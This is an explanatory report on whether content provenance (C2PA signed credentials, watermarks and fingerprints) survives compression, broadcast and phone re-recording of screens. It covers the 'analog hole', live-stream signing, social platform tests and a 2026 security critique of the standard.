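# Whether content provenance survives re-recording and lossy broadcast

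## What are content credentials, watermarks and the analog hole?

Content provenance is information about where a picture, sound recording or video came from and what people and software have done to it since. A publisher can attach it as a signed record inside the file, hide it as a faint signal in the picture or sound, or keep it in a registry that anyone with a copy can search. The best-known standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft helped found and which includes more than a hundred companies. Camera makers and AI companies have adopted the standard because it may let viewers find out who made a video even when they can't tell by eye whether it is synthetic. However, footage does not always stay in the signed file. Broadcasters compress it, and people use phones to record the light and sound coming from televisions.

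### One clip, from the studio to a phone

Suppose a broadcaster records an interview and wants people to be able to trace it later. *Durable Content Credentials*, an explainer from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the C2PA standard, describes a procedure for this. Software first adds a watermark, a hidden signal in the pixels and sound samples that a detector can read. The watermark carries bits called its payload, usually a short identifier. Software then computes a fingerprint, a short code derived from the content without changing it. Both go into the content credential, also called a manifest, which is a cryptographically signed record of the clip's origin and edits. The broadcaster puts one copy of the credential in the file and another on a server. The watermark has to be added before signing, because adding it afterwards would change the data that the signature protects.

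Next the clip goes out on air. The transmission chain decodes the file and encodes it again at a bit rate that fits the channel, a process called transcoding. Viewers see nearly the same picture, but almost every byte is different. The credential contains a cryptographic hash, a number computed from the exact data of the studio file, and the broadcast data produces a different number. Compression also removes fine detail that people rarely notice. A watermark consists of such detail, so some of its bits may now be misread.

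The television decodes the stream and puts out light and sound. These carry no file, header or metadata field, so only what is in the picture and sound themselves reaches the room.

Then someone films the screen with a phone. The phone is at an angle and slightly out of focus, its microphone picks up the room's echo along with the loudspeaker, and it compresses the result into a new file. Capturing a screen, projection or print with a camera is called recapture, and capturing a loudspeaker's sound with a microphone is called re-recording. The new file does not contain the studio's credential. If the phone signs its recordings, the file may contain a new credential, which will correctly record that this phone captured this video on this evening. The watermark may still be readable, and enough of the picture may remain for the fingerprint to match, but only tests can show whether this happens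 in practice.

### What each technique can and cannot prove

C2PA (2025) describes a credential as having three parts: assertions, which are statements about the clip; a claim, which connects them to the signer; and a signature over the whole. Every credential must include an assertion called a hard binding, a cryptographic hash that ties it to the exact data of the file. *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media* (2024) points out that altering a single bit invalidates this binding. An innocent edit before posting alters far more than one. The binding is strict by design, because if it tolerated harmless changes it would have to tolerate some harmful ones too.

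A valid credential therefore proves only that a particular signer vouched for exactly this data and that nobody has changed it since. C2PA disclaims any judgement on whether the scene is true. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) discusses that limit and another, that a signature cannot reveal events nobody recorded. Signing software on an untrusted device can attest only to the data it receives, according to *Signing Right Away* (2025), so it could sign a fabricated image.

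A watermark has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to content credentials. It can outlast the file because it is part of the picture or sound, but it holds very little data, and a capable attacker can remove it or copy it onto other content. Finding a watermark shows that somebody embedded that identifier in content resembling this. Because most media never had a watermark, the absence of one shows almost nothing.

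Fingerprints need no cooperation from whoever made the content, so an archive can register footage from decades ago. Nobody can strip a fingerprint out of a clip, because nothing was added to it. But matching is approximate, and each new entry in the registry increases the chance of a wrong match. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) calculate in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that a service with a false-match rate of one in ten million per comparison and a registry of 98,985 images should expect about one false match for every hundred unregistered pictures that people submit.

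A soft binding is a watermark or fingerprint that lets a reader look up a missing credential. For the clip on the phone, a detector would read the identifier in the watermark and use it to find the copy of the credential on the server. The fingerprint would serve as a check that the credential belongs to this content, and the reader's software would verify the signature. The Content Authenticity Initiative says one strength of watermarks is that they survive "pictures of pictures" and re-recording, but its explainer gives no test results.

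Even a perfect lookup cannot verify a re-recorded clip with high confidence. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), examined 60 combinations of results from a credential, a watermark and a fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence, and they reduce to two situations: the attached credential is valid and its hash matches the file, or a watermark leads to a stored credential whose hash matches the file. A clip filmed off a television with a phone cannot meet either condition. The lookup can still return the studio's genuine credential for the original interview and give the reader good reason to think that the copy derives from it, but it cannot rule out a cut, a crop or a replaced sentence. The study recommends showing such results only to forensic investigators, not to the general public, which seems to me too strict for broadcast footage,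 where exact copies are rare.

### Where the term "analog hole" comes from

The phrase "analog hole" comes from the film industry's fight against copying. *Copy Protection for DVD Video* (Bloom, Cox and colleagues, 1999) describes a problem engineers faced when designing such protection in the late 1990s. Two bits in the header of the video stream specified whether a recorder could copy the film freely, once or never. Those bits were trivial to strip out, and they vanished anyway when a player converted the video into an analog signal. The engineers therefore decided to put the same instruction in a watermark. A compliant recorder would detect the watermark however the video arrived and would not record it. A compliant player would not play an unscrambled disc that carried the "never copy" mark. The engineers' motto was "keeping honest people honest", and they did not expect to stop determined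 pirates.

The term "analog hole" was in use by June 2002. The MPAA, the Hollywood studios' trade association, defined it in *Content Protection Status Report II* (2002) as the conversion of protected digital content into analog form, which loses the protection, and then back into unprotected digital form. The MPAA wanted the government to require every analog-to-digital converter to recognise and obey a watermark. Its next update, *Content Protection Status Report III* (2002), reported that a promising solution had suffered a setback that July.

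The studios were still asking four years later, when they supported a House bill, H.R. 4569, that would have required devices to respond to an existing copy-control signal and to a watermark called VEIL (Senate Judiciary Committee, *The Analog Hole*, 2006). Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Electronics Association objected that, according to VEIL's own documents, the watermark failed 42% of the time and caused a noticeable difference in 29% of test clips. Making a watermark strong enough to survive tends to make it visible, a tradeoff that designers of provenance watermarks also face.

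At that hearing, "the analog hole" mainly meant a cable connection. Chris Cookson of Warner Brothers placed it in the last three feet between the set-top box and an old television, and Shapiro treated handheld camcorders as a separate matter. In discussions of provenance, the term more broadly covers any loss of digital protection or information when content is played as light or sound and recorded again, including by a phone in a living room.

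Provenance also differs from copy protection in its aim, which is to preserve a copy's history rather than prevent copying. It therefore doesn't depend on the recorder's cooperation. Hollywood's plan needed a law covering every converter, because a pirate could simply choose a device that ignored the mark. With provenance, the phone making the recording doesn't have to detect the watermark, because someone can check for it months later. Provenance is harder in another respect, because its watermark must carry many more bits through the same loudspeaker or screen. A copy-control watermark needed only two bits to convey one of a handful of instructions, but a provenance watermark has to identify one item among perhaps millions.

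### Two different failures

Provenance can fail because a genuine history is lost or because a fake acquires a history it should not have. Young and colleagues call these removal and misattribution, and list both among the attacks on provenance.

Provenance is often lost without an attacker, for example when someone transcodes a file or takes a screenshot. *AMMeBa* (2024), a large survey of misinformation that fact-checkers had examined, found that screenshots of social media posts were especially common among the screenshots in its collection, even though most platforms make resharing easy. It suggests this may be because a screenshot stays the same when the platform edits or restricts the original. The immediate result of lost provenance is only that the viewer does not know where the picture came from. The harm could grow if credentials become common and viewers start to distrust anything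 without them.

Misattribution is worse for the individual viewer, who gets a wrong answer instead of none. It can come from a false match, where a detector reports unmarked content as marked or a registry reports unregistered content as registered. It can also come from a forged watermark, or from a recapture attack, in which someone films a fake on a screen with a signing camera to give it a genuine credential. *How Relevant is the Turing Test in the Age of Sophisbots?* (2019) called this an "analog hole" attack too, so the phrase now describes both lost provenance and misattribution. In the running example, the phone's signature alone would not distinguish a filmed interview from a filmed deepfake.

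A better watermark reduces loss but doesn't address the problem of a signing camera. A more lenient detector also reduces loss, but it produces more false matches, so a survival figure is hard to interpret without knowing what rule the detector used.

### How researchers measure survival

The simplest measure is bit accuracy, the share of payload bits that the detector reads correctly. A detector scores about 0.5 on unmarked content by chance, so 0.6 is poor.

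Exact recovery, the share of items whose whole payload is recovered without error, is a stricter measure than bit accuracy, and the two can differ widely. In one test by Kazempourradi and colleagues, images carrying a 256-bit watermark called PixelSeal went through ordinary JPEG compression. Bit accuracy was 0.988, but only 31.8% of the images yielded all 256 bits correctly. If the errors had been independent, that share would have been below 5% (0.988 to the 256th power). The errors were evidently concentrated in difficult images, which an average over all bits doesn't show.

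Between these lies the expected-payload test. The verifier already has a payload in mind, compares it with the bits that the detector read, and declares the watermark present when at least k of the n bits match. To choose k, one asks how often unmarked content would pass by accident. If its bits behave like independent tosses of a fair coin, the probability is

P(k, n) = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed from i = k to i = n.

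Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n positions match, and 2ⁿ is the number of possible bit strings, all equally likely. For a 100-bit payload, the probability of a false match is about 0.83 in a million at k = 74 and about 2.3 in a million at k = 73, so 74 is the smallest threshold that keeps it below one in a million.

Suppose a poor channel, such as a phone filming a television, flips each of the 100 bits with a probability of 20%. On average, 80 bits still match, with a standard deviation of 4, so a recording passes the test of 74 or more matches about 94% of the time. Exact recovery without error correction requires all 100 bits to survive, which has a probability of 0.8 to the power of 100, or about two in ten billion. To recover the message exactly from a typical recording, an error-correcting code, which adds spare bits so that a decoder can repair mistakes,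 would have to correct about twenty errors.

The 94% figure applies only when the verifier knows which payload to look for, as a newsroom does when checking whether a clip is its own broadcast. Someone who receives the clip in a message doesn't know the payload, so they must either recover the identifier exactly or compare the bits with every payload in a registry. Each comparison adds another chance of an accidental match. Even if that chance is guaranteed to be at most one in a million per payload, checking a million registered payloads could still produce an average of one accidental match per clip.

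The length of the payload also matters, as the thresholds used by Kazempourradi and colleagues show.

| Payload (bits) | Matching bits required | Share required | False matches per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | no threshold is enough | – | 15, even if all 16 match |
| 32 | 30 | 94% | 0.12 |
| 64 | 51 | 80% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 74 | 74% | 0.83 |
| 256 | 167 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 1,024 | 589 | 58% | 0.83 |

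If a channel flips 20% of the bits, a 32-bit payload would pass only about 3% of the time. Longer payloads tolerate a higher error rate because random variation averages out over more bits, but embedding more bits can make each one weaker.

A 16-bit payload is too short for this test. Even under the strictest rule, which requires every bit to match, random bits would pass about 15 times in a million. The test needs at least 20 bits, all of them correct. AudioSeal and WavMark, two leading audio watermarks, carry only 16 bits each, so a verifier has to rely on their blind detectors, which report whether a watermark is present without reference to an expected payload. Neither detector produced a false detection on the benchmark's 46 unmarked audio clips, but with so few clips, the true rate could still be as high as 7.7%.

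In blind detection, TrustMark, an openly available image watermark, produced false positives: its own detector reported a watermark in 5.9 to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the variant. Those figures count an image if the detector reported a watermark in any of four versions of it (untouched, compressed, shrunk or cropped); the rate per single reading was 2.1 to 4.4%. Error correction causes these false positives. TrustMark's decoder accepts any bit string that it can repair into a valid codeword, meaning a string that obeys the code's rules. There are so many valid codewords that a random 100-bit string is often close enough to one to be repaired, so the decoder "corrects" noise into a well-formed identifier.

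When Kazempourradi and colleagues applied the 74-bit test to the same readings, none of the 85 unmarked images produced a false match. The remedy appears sound, but 85 images are too few to demonstrate a false-match rate of one in a million. Based on these observations alone, the true rate could be as high as 4.2%. The one-in-a-million figure depends on the formula and its coin-toss assumption, which has some support because the number of matching bits in unmarked images closely followed the predicted distribution.

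The value of a survival figure depends partly on whether the test was physical or simulated. In a physical test, researchers play the content through real loudspeakers or screens and capture it with real microphones or cameras. In a simulated test, software imitates playback and capture. Kazempourradi and colleagues simulated recapture for their fingerprint trials by applying a change of perspective, defocus, sensor noise, an altered tone curve and JPEG compression. Simulation is inexpensive and repeatable, and it allows researchers to test every method on identical inputs. But it includes only the distortions programmed into it, so a watermark that passes may still fail when someone films an actual television.

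## Does a signed credential survive transcoding and broadcast?

Ordinary compression is enough to break a clip's signed credential, so the credential usually fails long before anyone re-records the clip from a television with a phone. Signed provenance can continue only if whoever re-encodes the clip also signs it again, but nobody does this at several points between a newsroom and a social media feed.

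### Why re-encoding breaks the binding

Video encoders save space by rounding. An encoder divides each frame into blocks, describes the detail in each block with a set of numbers, and rounds those numbers to multiples of a step size. Suppose one of the numbers is 37 and the studio's encoder uses a step of 8. The nearest multiple is 40, so the encoder stores 5, for five steps. The broadcast encoder has fewer bits available, so it uses a larger step of 12. It starts from the decoded value of 40 and stores 3, which a television decodes as 36. Few viewers could see the difference between 40 and 36, but the file now contains a 3 in place of a 5, and many other stored values have changed too.

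The hard binding is a hash of the file's stored bytes, so it no longer matches after transcoding. With a typical hash function such as SHA-256, changing one bit of the input flips about half of the 256 output bits. A validator, the software that checks credentials, can tell that the file has changed but not by how much, so it reports the same error for mild compression as for a replaced face.

The transcoder can't fix this by writing the new hash into the old credential. The claim contains a hash of every assertion, including the hard binding, and the signature covers the claim. Changing the hard binding would therefore require changing the claim, which would invalidate the signature. Only someone with the studio's private key could sign the new claim in the studio's name. The standard can't waive this requirement for broadcasters because it also stops forgers.

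An analog output carries no file, so it carries no credential. An HDMI connection is digital but also loses the credential, because it carries only decoded pictures and sound. A validator cannot distinguish a recording made from either connection from a file that never had a credential. This is a greater loss than a broken binding, because a transcoded file with its old credential attached fails the check, but the credential still names a possible source.

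### Signing again after each change

C2PA's remedy is for each party that alters a file to add its own credential. The party's software validates the incoming file, makes the change, hashes the new data, and then writes and signs a new manifest that lists the change and refers to the previous manifest. C2PA's implementation guidance requires every standard manifest to specify whether the signer created the item from scratch or opened an existing one for editing, so a transcoder should not present a received clip as its own new work.

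This repairs the history but weakens the guarantee. The studio's hash now refers to a file that the viewer doesn't have. The viewer can check that the studio signed the old manifest, but has to trust the transcoder that the old and new files show the same thing. A dishonest signer could name a genuine BBC manifest as the source of a fake, and every signature would still verify. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, trust decisions rest on the identity of the signer, so a long chain is only as reliable as the least careful accepted signer.

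That identity often belongs to a software tool. Quinn (2025) explains that the core standard has not covered the identity of people or organisations since version 2.0, from January 2024. The tool signs the manifest, and a publisher that wants its name attached adds a second signature under rules from a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group.

According to Norsk Video's documentation, an operator can configure its live-stream processing software to expect signed input and to link each new credential to the incoming one. If the software can't verify a segment's source, it still signs the segment, but without the link, and notifies the operator. A viewer receives a valid signature and would have to notice that the earlier history is missing.

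Some newsrooms have good reason to remove a camera's credential, because it may contain the place and exact time of filming, which could endanger a source. The standard allows people to redact such details, but many tools don't yet support this. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, therefore recommends "clean slate stamping", in which the newsroom removes every existing credential at publication and signs a new one that contains only what it is willing to vouch for. The audience then relies on the newsroom's word about where the footage came from, as it did before credentials existed.

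### A news clip from the camera to a social platform

The table follows a report through a conventional broadcast chain and through one where every party signs.

| Stage | Conventional chain | Chain where every party signs |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Usually no credential | Created |
| Edit | Dropped if the software lacks support | Replaced by one that refers to the camera's |
| Playout | Dropped | Kept only if equipment passes it on separately from the picture |
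| Broadcast encoder | None | New one, attached to the stream |
| Distributor | None | Replaced after transcoding |
| Set-top box | None | Checked, then lost in decoding |
| HDMI output | None | None |
| Social platform | Nothing to keep | New one from the platform, with no link to the broadcaster unless a soft binding supplies it |

The first two stages, filming and editing, are the easiest. Sony's PXW-Z300 signs footage as the reporter films. Sony (2026) describes it as the world's first camcorder to record C2PA metadata directly into video files. Sony's verification system can also trim a clip while preserving its signatures, according to RedShark News' *Sony leads with C2PA-compliant video verification to combat fake news* (2025). An editor with compatible software can then add captions and sign the result.

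At playout, the system that assembles the channel decodes the news report and joins it to the presenter's introduction, the station's logo and the adverts. The output is a continuous signal, so there is no longer a finished file for the report's credential to describe. The broadcast encoder has to create a new credential for the whole channel. If a distributor then makes lower-quality versions for slower connections, it changes the data again and has to sign each version itself.

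A set-top box with the right software could check the last of these signatures and tell the viewer the result. It then decodes the stream and sends only picture and sound through the HDMI port. If someone records that output and posts it, the recording won't carry the signature, even if everyone who handled the video up to that point cooperated.

### How C2PA signs live video

A publisher can sign a finished video file using a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes. Software hashes each piece of the file, then hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, which the publisher signs. A player can then check one piece without downloading the rest. A half-hour programme split into two-second pieces has 900 of them. Ten rounds of pairing can cover 1,024 pieces, so a player needs only about ten other hashes to connect any piece to the signed hash.

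A live programme can't use this method, because the final number depends on the last segment. Irdeto's *Extending trust into live video with C2PA* (2026) points out that nobody can anticipate what an interviewee will say next. Version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, therefore introduced signatures on individual segments, which typically last one to ten seconds. Version 2.4 followed in April. Segments can be signed in two ways.

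The simpler method puts a complete manifest in every segment. Each manifest refers to the one before it, according to *Manifest Box Validation*, the documentation for an open-source validator from the Streaming Video Technology Alliance. Without that link, an attacker could reorder or remove genuine segments, and each remaining segment would still pass validation on its own.

The method that uses less bandwidth, Verifiable Segment Info, puts the full manifest in an initial segment together with session keys, which are temporary signing keys. Every later segment needs only a small signature and its position in the sequence. *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (Ramos-Chávez, Raad and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced the extra bandwidth to 0.56% in a proof of concept, compared with the roughly 5% that earlier work reported for full manifests in streams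 below 1.5 megabits per second. At 1.5 megabits per second, 5% is 75 kilobits per second, about what a heavily compressed stereo soundtrack needs.

Session keys also help with a problem that Simmons and Winograd raised in *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media Using Open Standards-Based Metadata* (2024). The servers that deliver streams to viewers are not secure enough to hold a publisher's main signing key, and a hardware module that protects the key would probably be too slow for live television. With session keys, the main key can authorise a temporary key to sign the live stream in its place.

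Live signing does not make a signature survive transcoding. Each segment has an exact hash, so a distributor that re-encodes a segment invalidates its signature. Live signing works when the delivery network forwards the segments unchanged.

The Joint Video Experts Team, which maintains the main video coding standards, has developed a different approach called Digitally Signed Content. It places signatures inside the compressed video itself, while C2PA uses the surrounding file structure (Pfaff, Sühring and colleagues, 2025, *Trustworthy Authentication Mechanism for Video Coding at an Elementary Stream Level*). A broadcaster should therefore be able to move the same compressed video into another container without losing the signatures. Each signature also covers the hash of the preceding segment. A viewer who tunes in halfway can't immediately verify the first segment they receive without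 the one before it, but verifying the next segment confirms both.

This design also allows for adverts. The broadcaster marks the point where signed content stops, another party inserts unsigned or separately signed material, and the signed content resumes afterwards. The start and end marks are part of the signed data, so an attacker can't move them to hide a cut. An identifier shared between audio and video can show that the publisher intended the two to go together, which matters because a false soundtrack can change an interview's meaning. But these signatures also cover compressed data, so transcoding breaks them and decoding discards them.

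Broadcasters have used credentials mainly on recorded files so far. BBC Research & Development tried a pre-release PXW-Z300 during a 2025 industry project, which Quinn lists among the first tests of C2PA with video footage. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast as a single MP4 file, according to IPTC. As of July 2026, IPTC knew of no live signing in production, and Sony, Unified Streaming and EZDRM had only demonstrated prototypes.

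Two demonstrations at the IBC trade show in Amsterdam that September came closer. Sony and Reuters showed a "near-live" system in which the camera continuously transfers footage and its C2PA data as the reporter films. Reuters editors package the segments from a shared store and send them to clients. A watermark serves as a fallback if somebody strips the credential, but the companies published no figures for how often that fallback works. Fraunhofer HHI's *IBC 2026* (2026) describes the other demonstration, a complete live chain for Digitally Signed Content that can also carry C2PA information.

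### What an over-the-air signature guarantees

ATSC 3.0, the newer American standard for over-the-air television, already uses digital signatures, but not to authenticate footage. Stations sign the signalling, the data a receiver uses to tune to a channel and find its content, because false signalling could redirect the receiver to something else (ATSC, 2020). They also sign the interactive applications that televisions download, so that bogus code can't run. Broadcasting Alliance describes encryption rather than signing for the programmes themselves.

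Signed signalling shows that a recognised station transmitted the channel, and a signed application shows which publisher is responsible for the software. Encryption limits who can watch but doesn't show who made the pictures. None of the three would detect a deepfake that a station broadcast by mistake.

According to TV Technology's *SiliconDust Becomes an ATSC 3.0 Certificate Authority*, ATSC president Madeleine Noland says that signed signalling lets televisions verify the source of broadcast content. That is fair for someone watching the channel at home, who learns that the signal comes from the real broadcaster. It doesn't help someone who receives a recording, because the recording doesn't include the signalling.

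A signature on the compressed video would come closer to content provenance. DVB, the family of standards European broadcasters use, supports the same video codecs as Digitally Signed Content, so a DVB channel could in principle carry those signatures too. They would identify the party that encoded the programme, which is often not the newsroom that filmed a particular report.

### Tracing a broadcast clip posted online

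Simmons and Winograd consider what a social platform could do with a broadcast news clip whose credential no longer works. Both worked for Verance, a company that develops broadcast watermarks, and they reasoned about the scenarios rather than testing them.

1. If the file contains a credential from a registered distributor and the hash matches, the platform accepts the clip without using a watermark.
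2. Otherwise, the platform looks for a watermark. If it finds none, the clip remains unverified.
3. If it finds one, it uses the identifier to fetch the broadcaster's credential. The attempt fails if the identifier doesn't lead to a registered broadcaster or if no approved broadcaster signed the credential.
4. If the credential is trustworthy and its hash matches the clip, the platform accepts the clip.
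5. If the credential is trustworthy but the hash doesn't match, the platform can fetch the broadcaster's original.

Almost any re-encoded clip will end at step 5 at best. The platform then has a genuine original and an upload that may not be faithful to it. Simmons and Winograd suggest that the platform could post the two together, let the uploader choose, compare them automatically, replace the upload, or send both to moderators. They advise against simply warning viewers about every mismatch, since innocent edits would cause so many warnings that viewers would stop paying attention.

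The main example is a half-hour evening news programme. Someone records it from the HDMI output and posts 20 seconds. The recording never had a credential, so the first step fails. But the broadcaster has put a watermark in the programme that combines a fixed identifier for the channel with a code that changes over time. It has also made its own copy of the broadcast in short pieces and signed a credential for each stretch. The platform uses the codes at the beginning and end of the clip to work out which stretch to request, and can then assemble an official version of the same 20 seconds. The length of each signed stretch sets a minimum delay before the official version is available, which could matter for breaking news.

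The changing code also helps with programmes that the broadcaster has published online. If a user downloads a half-hour programme and extracts a 20-second clip, the code identifies which part the clip came from. If the watermark were the same throughout, it would lead back only to the whole programme, and the platform would have to offer viewers all 30 minutes.

This procedure uses the watermark only to find the credential, and trust comes from the credential's signature. Simmons and Winograd credit the idea to England and colleagues, whose AMP system (Authentication of Media via Provenance) was a forerunner of C2PA. In January 2019 the director of a news organisation asked Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, what anyone could do about deepfakes, and Microsoft began AMP within a year. In 2021 Microsoft and the BBC joined Adobe, Arm, Intel and Truepic to found C2PA, which combined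 Microsoft's work on video with Adobe's on still images.

England and colleagues assumed that the watermark would contain a signature. Simmons and Winograd leave the signature out, which seems practical given how little data a broadcast watermark can carry. The audio watermark they propose carries one 50-bit packet every 1.5 seconds. An address fits in one packet, but a common 512-bit signature would fill eleven, or 16.5 seconds of sound, which is most of a 20-second clip.

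Treating the watermark as a pointer gives some protection against forgery. If someone copies a broadcaster's watermark onto a fake, the platform will retrieve the genuine programme, and comparing the two will expose the difference. Without that comparison, a platform that only displayed the broadcaster's name or linked to the original could make the fake more convincing. If the platform automatically replaced watermarked uploads with the original, it would also erase legitimate commentary and satire that reuse the footage.

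The C2PA standard covered only part of this procedure when Simmons and Winograd wrote. A credential could include the location of the original, but the standard did not specify how a platform should use that location after a failed check. The standard also dealt mainly with files that had once contained a credential, and a recording of a broadcast has never contained one.

### Which social platforms keep credentials

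Platforms transcode uploads into many versions, and the original credential would not match any of them, even if left untouched. To preserve provenance, a platform has to validate the credential on arrival and sign each new version. Publishers have a similar but smaller task on their own websites. IPTC advises them to sign every size of image their systems generate and to configure their delivery networks not to strip credentials.

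The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) tested what happens to one signed file when it is posted to social media. Reporters generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it contained a credential, and posted it to eight platforms with default settings. All eight removed the credential, and none let users see its contents. Only YouTube told viewers that the video might not be real, in a description they had to click to open. The test used only one video, but each platform probably handles most uploads the same way, and eight failures out of eight are unlikely to be chance.

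Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, has run larger tests, but they measured a different outcome, whether platforms visibly label AI content. For its first audit, *Tech platforms fail to label AI content*, Indicator published 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. For *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, from March 2026, Indicator created more than 200 new images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what it posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit.

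The improvement doesn't show that more credentials survive, because a platform can read a credential during upload, add a label and then discard the credential. LinkedIn does roughly this with images. IPTC reported in July 2026 that LinkedIn displays the Content Credentials icon and some details but strips the metadata from the image it shows, so users can't check the image with an independent validator. They have to trust the details LinkedIn displays, but they still get more information than they would from a platform that discards the credential without reading it.

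The audits also combine failures that have different causes. Indicator found that Meta apparently did not add credentials to its own AI images and videos, so other platforms had none to read. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) reports that Meta used a different metadata field, which Instagram recognised in some images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest recognised C2PA data from OpenAI but not from Google. Platforms evidently do not yet apply the common standard consistently, even when files arrive with their metadata intact.

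### What the 2026 critique found

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption made so far that a credential works as intended if the file arrives unchanged. Their team, which includes researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County and the US National Security Agency, analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the C2PA specification and tested validators. They conclude that nobody should yet rely on the standard for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence.

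One objection to the phrase "exact data of the file" is that C2PA lets a signer define an exclusion range, a set of positions in the file that the hash doesn't cover. Some exclusion is unavoidable, because a credential stored inside a file can't contain a hash of itself. The standard also allows signers to exclude other metadata, so that a photographer can later remove a location for privacy. But anyone who can delete excluded data can also change it. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone put GPS coordinates in the exclusion range, and the researchers replaced them with false ones. A validator that had passed C2PA's conformance programme displayed the false location without detecting the change.

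The finding means that a viewer can't assume the signer backs every detail displayed beside a valid credential. For a news photograph, a false location can be as misleading as a false picture. The finding doesn't mean that an attacker can replace a face and keep a valid credential, because the hard binding still protected the picture in that example. Golaszewski and colleagues propose covering the whole file and using additional signatures to handle redactions. The exclusion range also doesn't help a credential survive transcoding, since the hash still has to cover the compressed picture and sound.

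Their findings on revoked certificates matter more for a chain of signers, because each additional signer adds another key that could be stolen or misused. C2PA makes it optional for validators to check whether an authority has revoked a signer's certificate, for instance after such a compromise. Nikon revoked a certificate in November 2025 after a photographer showed how to make one of its cameras sign an AI image. Months later, one validator still reported the image's signature as valid and another as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. ATSC 3.0 is stricter. TV Technology reports that a station's internet outage can cause televisions to reject its broadcasts unless the station has a way to keep supplying proof that its certificate is still good.

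The researchers also replaced the trusted timestamp on a signed image without being detected. The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can remove it and attach another. Some credentials also stop working without any attack. An image from a pilot programme by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The team attributes such failures partly to expired certificates. Archives that keep footage for decades would have to plan for them.

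Golaszewski and colleagues say that C2PA version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 resolves none of their remaining concerns. IPTC, which promotes the standard to publishers, wrote in July 2026 that recent versions had fixed problems in early ones, for example by requiring secure timestamps. That requirement doesn't answer the objection about timestamps, because the attack replaces one valid timestamp with another.

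## Do watermarks survive compression and transmission?

A platform can't verify the credential on a re-encoded news clip, so it has to read the watermark to trace the clip. Most current watermarks survive one round of ordinary compression, such as JPEG, MP3 or H.264. They are much less robust to cropping and to newer audio codecs that rebuild the sound with a neural network.

### Why compression damages watermarks

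A lossy codec saves space by storing less accurately whatever people are least likely to notice. An MP3 encoder splits sound into frequency bands and rounds more coarsely wherever a louder sound will drown out the error, an effect called masking. JPEG uses larger rounding steps for fine texture than for broad areas of light and dark. Watermark designers want to make their changes in the same places, where people are least likely to notice them. AudioSeal's developers, for example, trained it with a masking-based penalty that favours changes covered by louder sound.

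A watermark can survive rounding, though. The broadcast encoder in the earlier example rounded values to multiples of 12. Suppose a watermark adds 2 to a value to represent a 1. A value of 37 becomes 39, but both round to 36, so the change disappears. A value of 41 becomes 43, which is past the midpoint between 36 and 48, so it rounds to 48 instead of 36 and the change grows from 2 to 12. If the values are spread evenly, one in six crosses a midpoint, so the average change is still 2 and a detector that combines hundreds of values can still read the bit.

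This averaging fails for faint detail, where most values are close to zero. If a watermark changes a value from 1 to 3, compression rounds both to 0. Heavy compression reduces nearly all fine detail to zero, erasing any watermark stored in that detail.

One remedy is to put the watermark in parts of the picture or sound that people notice, because the codec has to keep those parts reasonably accurate. Ingemar Cox and colleagues did this in the 1990s with spread-spectrum watermarking, which spreads a pseudo-random pattern thinly over many perceptually important components so that removing it would visibly or audibly harm the content.

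Developers of more recent watermarks train two neural networks together, one to learn where to hide the payload and one to read it, and distort the marked content in between. If compression destroys the payload, training adjusts both networks so that more of it gets through next time. Rounding in the codec makes this difficult because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded output unchanged, which gives no indication of which way to adjust the networks. Developers either replace the codec with a smooth approximation during training, or run the real codec and treat the rounding step as if it had changed nothing when they calculate the adjustment. Either way, the networks learn to handle the distortions used in training and may fail on others.

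### Results after ordinary compression

The October 2026 benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues covers all three media. It tested 12 watermarking methods, some at several strengths, which gave 25 configurations for images, 7 for audio and 7 for video. The material was 85 images, 46 audio clips (40 of speech and 6 of music) and six video clips of 2.5 seconds each. Every marked item then went through a set of routine changes:

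- **Images (14 changes):** JPEG and WebP compression, shrinking, cropping, blur and changes of brightness.
- **Audio (10 changes):** MP3 and AAC at bit rates from 64 kilobits per second upwards, resampling, a reduction in volume and added noise.
- **Video (8 changes):** H.264 and H.265 compression, in two cases after shrinking or cropping.

To pass, a configuration had to keep a bit accuracy of at least 0.95 after one common kind of compression: JPEG at quality 75 for images, MP3 at 128 kilobits per second for audio, or H.264 at quality setting CRF 23 for video. It had to reach 0.95 both on average and on the worst group of content, such as one image collection or one video clip. It also needed an open licence and evidence that the method rarely detects a watermark in unmarked content.

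The table gives results for a selection of configurations. Exact recovery for TrustMark is after error correction, which the other methods shown don't have.

| Watermark | Payload (bits) | Compression | Bit accuracy, average | Bit accuracy, worst group | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelSeal, default | 256 | JPEG 75 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 76.5% |
| TrustMark-Q, default | 61, sent as 100 | JPEG 75 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 100% |
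| ChunkySeal | 1,024 | JPEG 75 | 0.934 | 0.789 | 3.5% |
| DWT-DCT | 64 | JPEG 75 | 0.518 | 0.508 | 0% |
| AudioSeal, base model | 16 | MP3 128 | 0.997 | 0.979 | 97.8% |
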